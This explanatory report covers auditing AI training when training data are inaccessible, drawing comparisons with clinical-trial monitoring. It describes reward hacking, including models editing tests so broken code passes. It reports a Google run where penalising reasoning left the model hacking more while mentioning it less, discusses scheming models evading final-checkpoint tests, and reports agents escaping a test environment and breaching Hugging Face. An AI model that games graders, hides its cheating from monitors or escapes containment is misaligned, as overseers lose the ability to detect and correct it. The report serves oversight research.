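# Overseeing model training when auditors cannot see the training data

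## What does an auditor of model training need to check, and why is the data out of reach?

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text, and most of its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers inside it, until its output resembles the examples in a dataset or scores well on set tasks. The developer chooses the examples and how to score the tasks, and these choices strongly influence whether the model tells the truth and accepts correction.

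Customers, governments and insurers want to know how developers make those choices, and few of them want to rely on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing in this field as third-party verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their practices against relevant standards. It calls for auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors often cannot get the part of that information that consists of training data, and the developer has no power to grant access to some of the data.

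### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer gathers web pages, books and computer code, and the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then trains it on a much smaller set of example conversations, which people or earlier models wrote to show how it should respond. Some of these examples are included for safety, such as a refusal to help with a weapon or a reply of "I don't know."

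To produce preference data, an annotator (a person or another model) compares two answers and marks the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Any trait that annotators consistently favour will raise an answer's score, even if that trait is flattery.

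In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a reward model, a set of software tests or another language model with a marking guide. A task with its tools and grader is called an environment, and the record of an attempt is called a rollout. Graders are imperfect, and a model is reward hacking when it learns to satisfy the grader without doing the job, for instance by editing the tests so that its broken code passes.

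Alignment-relevant training is any training that shapes a model's values, honesty or obedience to oversight, whatever the stage is called. Preference data, reinforcement learning rewards and safety fine-tuning clearly qualify, and most pretraining text does not. An environment meant only to teach programming becomes alignment-relevant if its grader rewards cheating, so an auditor cannot rely on asking only for data labeled "safety".

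### What the auditor has to confirm

The simplest claim to check is that the developer used certain data, such as a particular set of safety examples. It is harder to confirm that the developer left certain data out, because a single undisclosed file would make that claim false. The auditor therefore has to know that the record is complete as well as accurate. For example, Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train on auditors' test questions without consent. They suggest planting "canary" data in the tests to help show whether a model was trained on them.

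A developer may also claim that it followed a declared procedure, which specifies the filters, the reward and the order of steps. Real runs rarely go to plan. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue unintended goals, describes in its proposal *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) how developers go back to an earlier point and branch the run, repair a faulty grader or add a dataset halfway through. The proposal is for developers to log what they saw and did each time, and to share the log with outsiders. Without a record like this, an auditor cannot tell a sensible repair from a protocol deviation, which is any deliberate or accidental departure from the procedure declared in advance.

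An auditor also needs to check the claim that training did not reward concealment. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists a version of this claim first among four that a developer must be able to make: "Subversion was not incentivized during training." Subversion here means a model's attempts to defeat the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month project inside OpenAI that includes the same question.

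This claim concerns what the training did to the model, and it can be false even when all the others are true. A developer might use exactly the data and procedure it listed and still produce a model that hides things. In Apollo Research's account, the cause may be local, such as one broken fine-tuning dataset, or it may be a mild pressure spread over hundreds of environments. The developer's own repairs are another possible cause. For example, staff might notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and respond by training it on examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once is reasonable, but if staff do it often enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to keep its reasoning clean for the reader.

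Nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is too much, as Apollo Research concedes. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption, but the difficulty it describes exists whoever does them. Methods for measuring the pressures are very new. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a quantitative framework for them, appeared only in December. An auditor therefore has no agreed test for confirming that training did not reward concealment.

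An auditor needs to check both integrity, meaning whether the training record is true, and content, meaning whether the data and rewards are any good. The record consists of the data lists, code, settings, reward definitions, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training) that a developer keeps about a run. A developer can keep accurate records of a dataset that teaches flattery, or lose half the logs from a run on excellent data, so the auditor has to check each separately. The two checks also require different kinds of access. An auditor can test some of the record's integrity without reading it. If the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a file in advance, the auditor can later use it to check whether the file has changed, without learning what the file contains. To judge content, a person or program has to examine the data or infer their quality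 from the model's behaviour.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This helps them with harder problems, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls it a boon for safety researchers, who can check the reasoning as well as the answer. An auditor who cannot see the training data might reasonably start by reading the chain of thought.

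*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model under such a penalty can improve its score either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. Over the course of the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google also looked at a comparable run with the thoughts removed from view, so that they were no longer under direct pressure. Talk of hacking stayed roughly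 constant in that run, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

If 26% more of the telltale features means 26% more hacks, which is a simplification, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, the model produced 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than in the use of suspicious words. On these assumptions, a monitor that counted suspicious words would have given a more misleading result than a person who found each hack in the solutions and then checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

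After such a run, the model probably cheats more than an earlier version did, but it talks about cheating less than half as much. An auditor who sees only the finished model's reasoning would therefore think it seems to have improved. The auditor could correct that impression by checking the reward definition, which specifies the text the penalty applies to, by testing early checkpoints, or by looking closely at the model's solutions. Reading every task in the dataset might not reveal the error, because the tasks themselves may have been faultless.

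The error also shows why integrity requires more than honesty. If a developer documents a penalty on final answers but the code applies it to the reasoning, the record is false even though nobody has lied.

Google's run was small and "not part of any production model", so its figures do not describe the Gemini 4 that people use, but it does show that the mechanism occurs in practice. It is less certain whether much more serious faults can become hidden in the same way. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model would escape tests of the final checkpoint only if it chose well when to scheme and its reasoning were also opaque. Apollo thinks such a model would probably have been easier to catch earlier in training, but says it is very uncertain about this.

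### Why the data are out of reach

A privacy barrier is any legal, commercial or technical limit that keeps an auditor from reading the training data. Developers most readily cite trade secrets, which Apollo Research divides into two kinds. Diffuse secrets, such as training data and a model's raw reasoning, are valuable only in bulk. A competitor with enough of the raw reasoning could train its own model to imitate the original. A developer can guard diffuse secrets by letting auditors work only on its own machines and restricting how much data leaves them. Concentrated secrets, such as a detail of the algorithm or the source of the reinforcement learning data, fit into a sentence or two. Network controls can't make an auditor forget one, so the developer has to fall back on a non-disclosure agreement. The closer an inspection gets to the rewards, the more concentrated secrets the auditor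 needs to know, because rollouts make little sense without knowing the objective, the main settings and how the developer filters out bad attempts.

Privacy is another obstacle to sharing training data with an auditor. Developers may train on users' conversations with earlier models, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Deleting names doesn't always make these conversations anonymous, since a rare disease and a small town can be enough to identify someone. Preference data can also reveal information about the annotators who supplied it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data, including disclosure to an auditor.

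Licences restrict some training data that are not secret. A publisher or data vendor may let a developer train on its material but forbid it to share copies with anyone else, so the developer cannot give an auditor its file of a book, even one that the public can buy.

Security is another reason to restrict access to training data, especially data relevant to alignment. Safety training uses material that a developer should not spread, such as requests for weapons instructions and attacks that have got past the model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about biosecurity test sets, in which even the answer keys may contain information that should not be widely published. Each extra copy of the data also increases the risk of theft.

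Finally, some data never reach the developer. In federated learning, several institutions, such as hospitals, train one model together by exchanging updates to its weights while each keeps its own records. The organisation that coordinates the training may have no more access to the data than the auditor does.

These reasons differ in who could set them aside. A developer can choose to show an auditor its own trade secrets, or a law can require it to. But it cannot waive its users' rights, change a publisher's contract on its own or open a hospital's files. When something is said to be confidential, it therefore helps an auditor to ask whom the confidentiality protects. Even justified secrecy can hide a poor record, and Apollo Research worries that the teams responsible for a model will face pressure to conclude that any failure was easy to diagnose and fix.

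Even if auditors had full access to the training data, there would be too much of it to read. A pretraining corpus could realistically contain ten trillion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute around the clock would need more than 50,000 years to finish it. Auditors will therefore have to sample, compare and infer, with or without full access.

### The clinical trial as a comparison

Clinical researchers have worked with a version of this problem for decades. A large drug trial has a sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, and many sites, the hospitals and clinics that enrol patients. The sponsor writes a protocol, which specifies in advance who may take part, what treatment they receive and what the staff must measure. A nurse might record a patient's blood pressure in the patient's chart, which is source data, meaning the original record. Someone at the site then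 copies the figure into a case report form, which carries a code number in place of the patient's name, and sends the form to the sponsor.

The sponsor therefore analyses the forms rather than the charts. The forms can contain copying errors, entries for missed visits that somebody filled in later, and occasionally patients who never existed. To guard against this, the sponsor sends monitors to the sites to compare forms with charts. It may also employ statisticians to compare the figures from all the sites at once, which is called central statistical monitoring. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, judges the results and can send its own inspectors.

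Proposals for AI auditing tend to draw on fields other than clinical trials. Brundage and colleagues, for example, use financial audit, aviation and information security. But a financial auditor can generally open the client's books, whereas in a clinical trial confidentiality limits what even the party responsible for the data can see. Trial data also come from many people, some more careful than others, and checking all of the data is expensive. Trial researchers have measured how often their checks catch known faults and how often they wrongly flag honest sites, which is the kind of evidence an auditor of model training would want.

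A trial monitor works for the sponsor, which wants to know whether a site is deceiving it, but an AI developer usually holds the training data itself and may be the party with something to hide. An outside auditor's role is therefore often closer to the regulator's than to the monitor's. A developer that buys data from suppliers, though, is in much the same position as a sponsor.

Anyone who wants to borrow the trial methods must first decide what corresponds to a trial site. In training, this monitored unit could be a data supplier, an annotator, a reinforcement learning environment, a training run or a participating institution. The choice matters because comparison finds units that differ from the rest, so it misses a fault that all of them share. Suppose that Google's misplaced penalty had applied equally in every environment of the run. A statistician comparing the environments might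 have seen them drift together and flagged none. Comparing the whole run with the similar run reveals the fault, because talk of hacking fell by 61% in one and hardly changed in the other. The developer has such pairs of runs on file, but an outside auditor would have to know to ask for them.

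## How much of their training do AI companies show outside auditors today?

As of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntary agreements that let small teams of outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, work inside each company and examine some of its training. How much they see depends on the terms, which differ a good deal between the two companies. Everyone else has to rely on what the companies and the assessors publish.

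### How embedded assessment began

In 2025, outsiders mostly tested models that were nearly finished. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how testers received early checkpoints, and in some cases the model's raw reasoning, to measure its abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. Outsiders came closest to the training with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly. OpenAI had fine-tuned a version to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing reviewers its methods and some rollouts. It changed the fine-tuning in response to their comments.

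OpenAI reviewed and approved what these testers published. In the contract excerpts it released, confidential information includes the terms of the agreement. A tester who signed such a contract could not freely tell readers what the company had withheld.

Pressure for deeper access grew in 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful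 external testing* (2026), better testing before release would not have helped, because the problem arose well before the final checkpoint.

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says these commitments cover training, evaluation and deployment. It also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

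### What OpenAI promised its four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under these agreements, Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, will look for misaligned behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, which builds tools for studying a model's internal computations, will help monitor training runs. The table lists the terms that bear on training, taken from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from OpenAI's announcement, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

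| Assessor | Training material promised | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training | Six people for four months |
| METR | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | That run only, in the first phase |
| Transluce | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
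| Goodfire | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

If delivered, this would be far more access than outsiders had in 2025. The intervention records promised to Apollo should help it tell repairs from protocol deviations.

The words "selected" and "relevant" limit what an assessor can conclude, though. If OpenAI picks the checkpoints and the data, an assessor can draw conclusions only about those, because the company might have left out bad ones, either on purpose or because it did not know which ones were bad. METR's terms are better because, within its one run, it sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints and rollouts, so it can learn something about the parts it never reads.

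The agreements also limit whom assessors can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

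Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may misremember a run or know only part of it, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts. But if Apollo learns in conversation why a dataset was added, and OpenAI does not attest to the reason and Apollo cannot confirm it independently, Apollo has to leave it out. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

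The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. According to Apollo, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers of the public report will know roughly what is missing, which the 2025 contracts would have made difficult. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

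None of the four arrangements clearly gives an outsider the access an employee has, and Transluce says that its own does not. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from Altman's promise, and he thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

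### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, OpenAI and Apollo publicly disagreed about what it meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements and says that the talks are continuing.

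Both accounts could be partly true, because Chen used the word "initial". Apollo's assessment has two stages, and OpenAI may have meant to open more of the training later. But the November announcement listed the material promised for the first stage, and that list referred to models and checkpoints in the plural. This wording fits Apollo's reading of the promise better, although the announcement never specified how many models or how much of their training OpenAI would open.

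Apollo said from the start that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access now offered is "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

Nightingale is probably right about at least one of those claims. Apollo is supposed to assess whether training rewarded subversion, and it says the cause could be a mild pressure spread over hundreds of environments. Apollo would learn something definite if it examined one part of one model's training and found a faulty reward, but finding nothing would leave it knowing very little about the rest of that run and less about other models. A narrow scope therefore lets Apollo disprove the claim but hardly confirm it, and OpenAI would need confirmation to reassure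 anyone.

### What Anthropic shows METR

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given a team from METR employee-like access. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. It compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of permanently stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

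Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the redaction covers.

These terms are more generous than OpenAI's, particularly on conversations with staff. But METR's access is based on what Anthropic's risk assessors can see, which may not be everything available to the people who build the datasets and rewards. Anthropic has not promised METR every training file. The comparison with bank examiners is also rather flattering, since examiners have legal powers and METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but it has announced employee-like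 access only for METR.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before getting this access. Anthropic had published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. The report expresses less confidence in this based on how the models were trained than based on how they behave. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" given the results of alignment tests, but only "somewhat unlikely" to have come from the specific processes used to train the models.

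Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

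Reading the private version therefore changed the outsiders' view of the safeguards, though it did not overturn their conclusion about risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing from it, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The change in their view is good evidence that redactions can mislead a careful reader even when the company is fairly open. It is weaker evidence about training data, because the reviewers read Anthropic's account of its work and had no independent access to the underlying files.

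Anthropic shared more with METR for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), supplying the private report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### What the law requires

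No US federal law requires a developer to show its training data to an outside auditor. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November programme meets its commitments under the same accord. The two companies' terms differ so much that the accord evidently lets each decide how much of its training an auditor sees.

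California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted work. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire any. SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law's definition of an incident covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the Hugging Face breach did not trigger the reporting requirement.

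The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the web domains they took the most material from, and state whether they used their customers' data. The summary covers fine-tuning and alignment as well as pretraining. It can show that a developer trained on user conversations, but not which answers its annotators preferred or what its graders rewarded. The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request but independent auditors cannot.

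### What courts have ordered

Copyright litigants have had access that few auditors can get. After The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company let lawyers and experts for the Times and other publishers search its training data on two virtual machines (isolated computing environments) that it controlled. In November 2024, the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search data from one of the machines after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching. They did not allege that the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested. Inspectors who work on the other party's machines need a secure copy of their results to protect against such losses, whoever is at fault.

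In the same case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and provide only the relevant conversations. Wang held that removing identifying details, together with a protective order restricting who could see the material, gave users enough privacy protection, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, the parties' experts argued about how large a sample they needed to find rare events, and the court settled on five million pairs of prompts and answers.

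Chat logs record how people use a model, so they are training data only if the developer later trains on them. Still, these cases weaken the argument that confidentiality makes inspection impossible. The judges protected users and trade secrets by limiting who could see the material and what they could do with it. The plaintiffs also received the whole sample, including the parts the developer thought irrelevant. But a lawsuit is slow and covers only the question in dispute, so a court looking for copied articles has no reason to examine whether a reward encouraged deception. The experts also usually cannot tell the public what they found.

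### How much access is enough?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes the fullest case for deep access. GovAI argues that the risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, which an evaluator cannot observe by only sending questions to a finished model. It recommends that assessments start with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disagreements.

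By that standard, OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are too short. An assessor who is present throughout training could see a change to the reward during a run and ask about it the same day, while one who arrives afterwards has to reconstruct the decision from the log.

The companies have real reasons for caution. Anthropic cites the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is sensible if an assessor has found a way around the company's monitors. But these are mostly reasons to keep information from leaving the company. They are much weaker reasons for letting an assessor on a company laptop see one part of a training run and not another. GovAI points out that embedding assessors in a company lets it give them more access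 under stronger security controls.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far an auditor can exchange access for other resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied how deeply each probe could access the model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For each combination, they kept the score of the best probe they could design. If two combinations give the same score, an auditor can exchange one resource for another, for example by accepting shallower access in return for more queries.

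The researchers tested the probes on three tasks. In the first, the probes estimated the gap between a simple classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 classifiers that the researchers had trained. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access. In the second, the probes had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. Access was decisive for this task, and the early layers, which are closest to the input, helped most. In the third, the probes had to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the probes' training.

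These results partly support the companies, since an auditor may not need to see inside the model at all to measure bias. But more queries could not make up for shallow access in the second task, which most resembles an audit of a developer that may have something to hide. Two of the three tasks used small artificial classifiers, so the exchange rates should not be applied to a frontier model.

In the study by Goyal and colleagues, "data" means queries to the model, and none of the probes had access to training data or a training record. The study cites an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to the public interface did not. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documentation and logs. Such a study could show whether intervention records of the kind OpenAI promised Apollo would help an auditor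 more than extra checkpoints. Neither side in the current negotiations can yet demonstrate which is more useful.

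## Who may see which records in a clinical trial?

A hospital that takes part in a clinical trial keeps its patients' named records, and outsiders see only what their jobs require. The sponsor's statisticians work from data that identifies patients by code, while a monitor or a government inspector may read the patients' charts. Drug trials have had common rules for this access since 1996, whereas AI companies still negotiate access with each assessor separately.

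That rulebook is the Good Clinical Practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry associations agree on shared standards. Its latest revision, E6(R3), became final in January 2025 and took effect in the European Union that July. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it in September, describing it in the Federal Register (2025) as "not binding on FDA or the public". The current text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), includes a second annex on trials that use ordinary health records. The annex will apply in the EU from January 2027.

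### One blood-pressure reading

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure and writes 148/92 in the chart, which also contains the patient's name and medical history. Under ICH E6(R3), source records should be "attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete", so the entry should show who made it and when.

A coordinator copies the blood pressure reading into the case report form under a code such as 014-007, and the hospital keeps the list that links codes to names. The sponsor's central staff can see that participant 014-007 had a reading of 148/92 at the third visit and compare it with earlier readings and with those of patients at other hospitals, but they cannot look up who the participant is.

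Suppose the coordinator types 184 instead of 148. A pressure of 184 is high but possible, so an automatic range check may accept it. If the sponsor's staff notice the jump, they can ask the hospital about it, but they may not correct it on their own. Under E6(R3), the sponsor should not change data that a site entered unless the investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at that site, has agreed in advance and the sponsor documents the reason. An audit trail, an automatic log of entries and changes, keeps both the wrong figure and the right one and shows who made the change.

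Somebody has to open the chart to find out which figure is right. The sponsor can send a monitor, who reads the chart at the hospital, sees the patient's name and must keep it confidential. The sponsor may also send an auditor who is independent of the trial to judge whether the whole process works, including the monitoring. A regulator's inspector can examine the chart, the form, the audit trail and the monitor's report. But US rules require the investigator to give the FDA patients' names only if particular cases need closer study or the agency has reason to doubt that the records are genuine.

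None of this would necessarily expose a nurse who invented 148/92 without taking the measurement. The chart and the form would agree, so the monitor would find no error. An inspector would need other evidence, such as an appointment book showing that the patient never came.

Some limits on access protect the accuracy of the trial more than the patient's privacy. In a blinded trial, the nurse does not know whether the patient is taking the drug or a placebo, because knowing might affect how she reads a borderline result. The sponsor's staff who deal with the hospital should not normally know either.

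Under E6(R3), the sponsor also "should not have exclusive control" of the data that sites enter, so that nobody can make undetectable changes. The hospital has its own chart and continuing access to the data it reported, so its records could reveal that a sponsor had altered a result. An AI developer usually holds the only copy of its training logs. It could change both the log and its list of training data so that they matched, and an auditor who compared them would find no discrepancy.

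### How much checking is enough?

Under ICH E6(R3), central monitoring can reduce the number of site visits "or be used on its own". Monitors should look for missing values, outliers and an "unexpected lack of variability", since real patients' readings vary. They should also compare trends within and across sites and look for signs of manipulation.

A sponsor could therefore run some trials without sending anyone to read a chart, but both the sponsor and the regulator would still have the right to send someone. Central monitoring in trials has always operated alongside this right, so it is a weaker precedent for an arrangement in which no outsider could ever open the original records.

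Under the guideline, sponsors should match their checks to the risk. Before the trial starts, the sponsor identifies the data and processes that matter most to patients' safety and to the result. It considers how likely faults in them are, how easy they would be to detect and how much harm they would do. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, the sponsor should check the final reading much more thoroughly than the patient's height. Monitors may check a sample of the data against patients' charts and change how much they sample when they find problems.

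How easily a fault can be detected matters at least as much in AI training as in clinical trials. Google's misplaced penalty made the model's reasoning look cleaner, which made the fault harder to detect. Under the guideline's approach, a fault like this would deserve more checking than its likelihood alone suggests.

The sponsor should also set acceptable ranges in advance where they are useful. It might decide that no more than 5% of participants should lack a final blood-pressure reading. If 8% lack one, the sponsor has to consider whether something is wrong with the trial as a whole. It reports important breaches and its response to them in the final trial report. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide later that 8% was fine.

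The sponsor decides what counts as important, and it has an interest in its drug succeeding. The guideline partly addresses this conflict of interest by requiring a written monitoring plan, which inspectors can compare with what the sponsor did. Under the guideline, regulators should not routinely request the sponsor's internal audit reports, in order "to preserve the independence and value of the audit function", but may seek one if they suspect serious violations or during legal proceedings. This reasoning is plausible, because auditors may write less candidly if every criticism goes to the government. However, an inspector may then not learn of a problem that the sponsor's own auditor has already found.

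E6(R3) also has a section on data governance, which covers data from first entry to destruction. Computer systems should record who has access and every change to the data. Staff should not disable the audit trail. They may modify it only in rare cases, such as to remove a patient's name entered by mistake, and they have to log the change. The sponsor should be able to trace every step between the reported data and the analysis, and should restrict editing before the final analysis.

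An equivalent log for a training run would record who changed a reward definition, when and why, and keep the old version. A developer could maintain one without showing outsiders any training data.

### When monitors could not visit

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic closed many hospitals to monitors. At first, most European regulators did not let monitors read patients' charts over the internet instead. The European Commission's *Guidance on the Management of Clinical Trials during the COVID-19 (Coronavirus) pandemic* (2020) said remote source data verification was "currently not allowed in most Member States" because it might infringe patients' rights. The guidance also ruled out sending monitors redacted copies, because preparing them would overburden hospital staff. Sponsors could postpone visits, hold them by telephone or video, and rely more on central monitoring.

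A month later, the European Commission's third version revised the rules on remote verification. *EU regulators expand use of remote source data verification in clinical trials* (Mezher, 2021) reports that the early exceptions covered "very few trials". They applied to trials of COVID-19 treatments or vaccines, and to the last stage of data cleaning in pivotal trials for serious conditions without a satisfactory treatment. In February 2021, regulators greatly widened the list.

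By the time of the European Commission's fifth version (2022), a sponsor could consider remote verification in any pivotal trial, in trials with particularly vulnerable patients, and wherever going without it would probably create unacceptable risks. The hospital could choose from the following methods, which show how differently an institution can open the same record:

| Method | What the monitor sees | Main safeguards |
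|---|---|---|
| Redacted copies | The requested pages, with a code in place of the name | A second member of staff checks the redaction; the monitor destroys any local copy and certifies it |
| Video review | The original chart on screen | Hospital staff control what appears; the monitor may not record it |
| Remote login | The electronic records of trial patients only | Read-only access with two-factor authentication and a log of who opened what |

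If a patient objected, nobody could check their records remotely. Investigators also had to agree, and sponsors were not to put undue pressure on them. The Commission wanted monitors to concentrate on critical data, such as the main measure of whether the drug worked.

The Commission did not regard a redacted copy as a source document. It thought monitors would probably have to recheck such data, and it told them to confirm on site, as soon as visits resumed, that each copy belonged to the patient with that code. Otherwise, a hospital could have sent a genuine page from the wrong chart, and the redaction would have hidden the mistake. An auditor who receives redacted training files has the same problem and needs a way to link each file to the original and to the training run that used it.

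Other regulators left more decisions to sponsors. CenterWatch's *Decision to Review On-site Data that Was Remotely Monitored Up to Sponsors* reports that the FDA let sponsors use their own risk assessments to decide whether to repeat remote checks on site. Unusual data or a high error rate at a particular site might justify a repeat. In Singapore, the HSA's *Guidance on the Conduct of Clinical Trials in Relation to the COVID-19* (2022) removed the requirement to notify the regulator before starting remote verification.

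E6(R3) now lists "remote and secure, direct read-only access to source records" among the ordinary methods of monitoring, subject to local law. Within five years, remote reading went from being prohibited in most EU countries to being a standard option. This history shows what regulators will tolerate once suitable controls are in place, but not how many errors monitors missed while working away from the trial sites.

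### Networks that never pool their records

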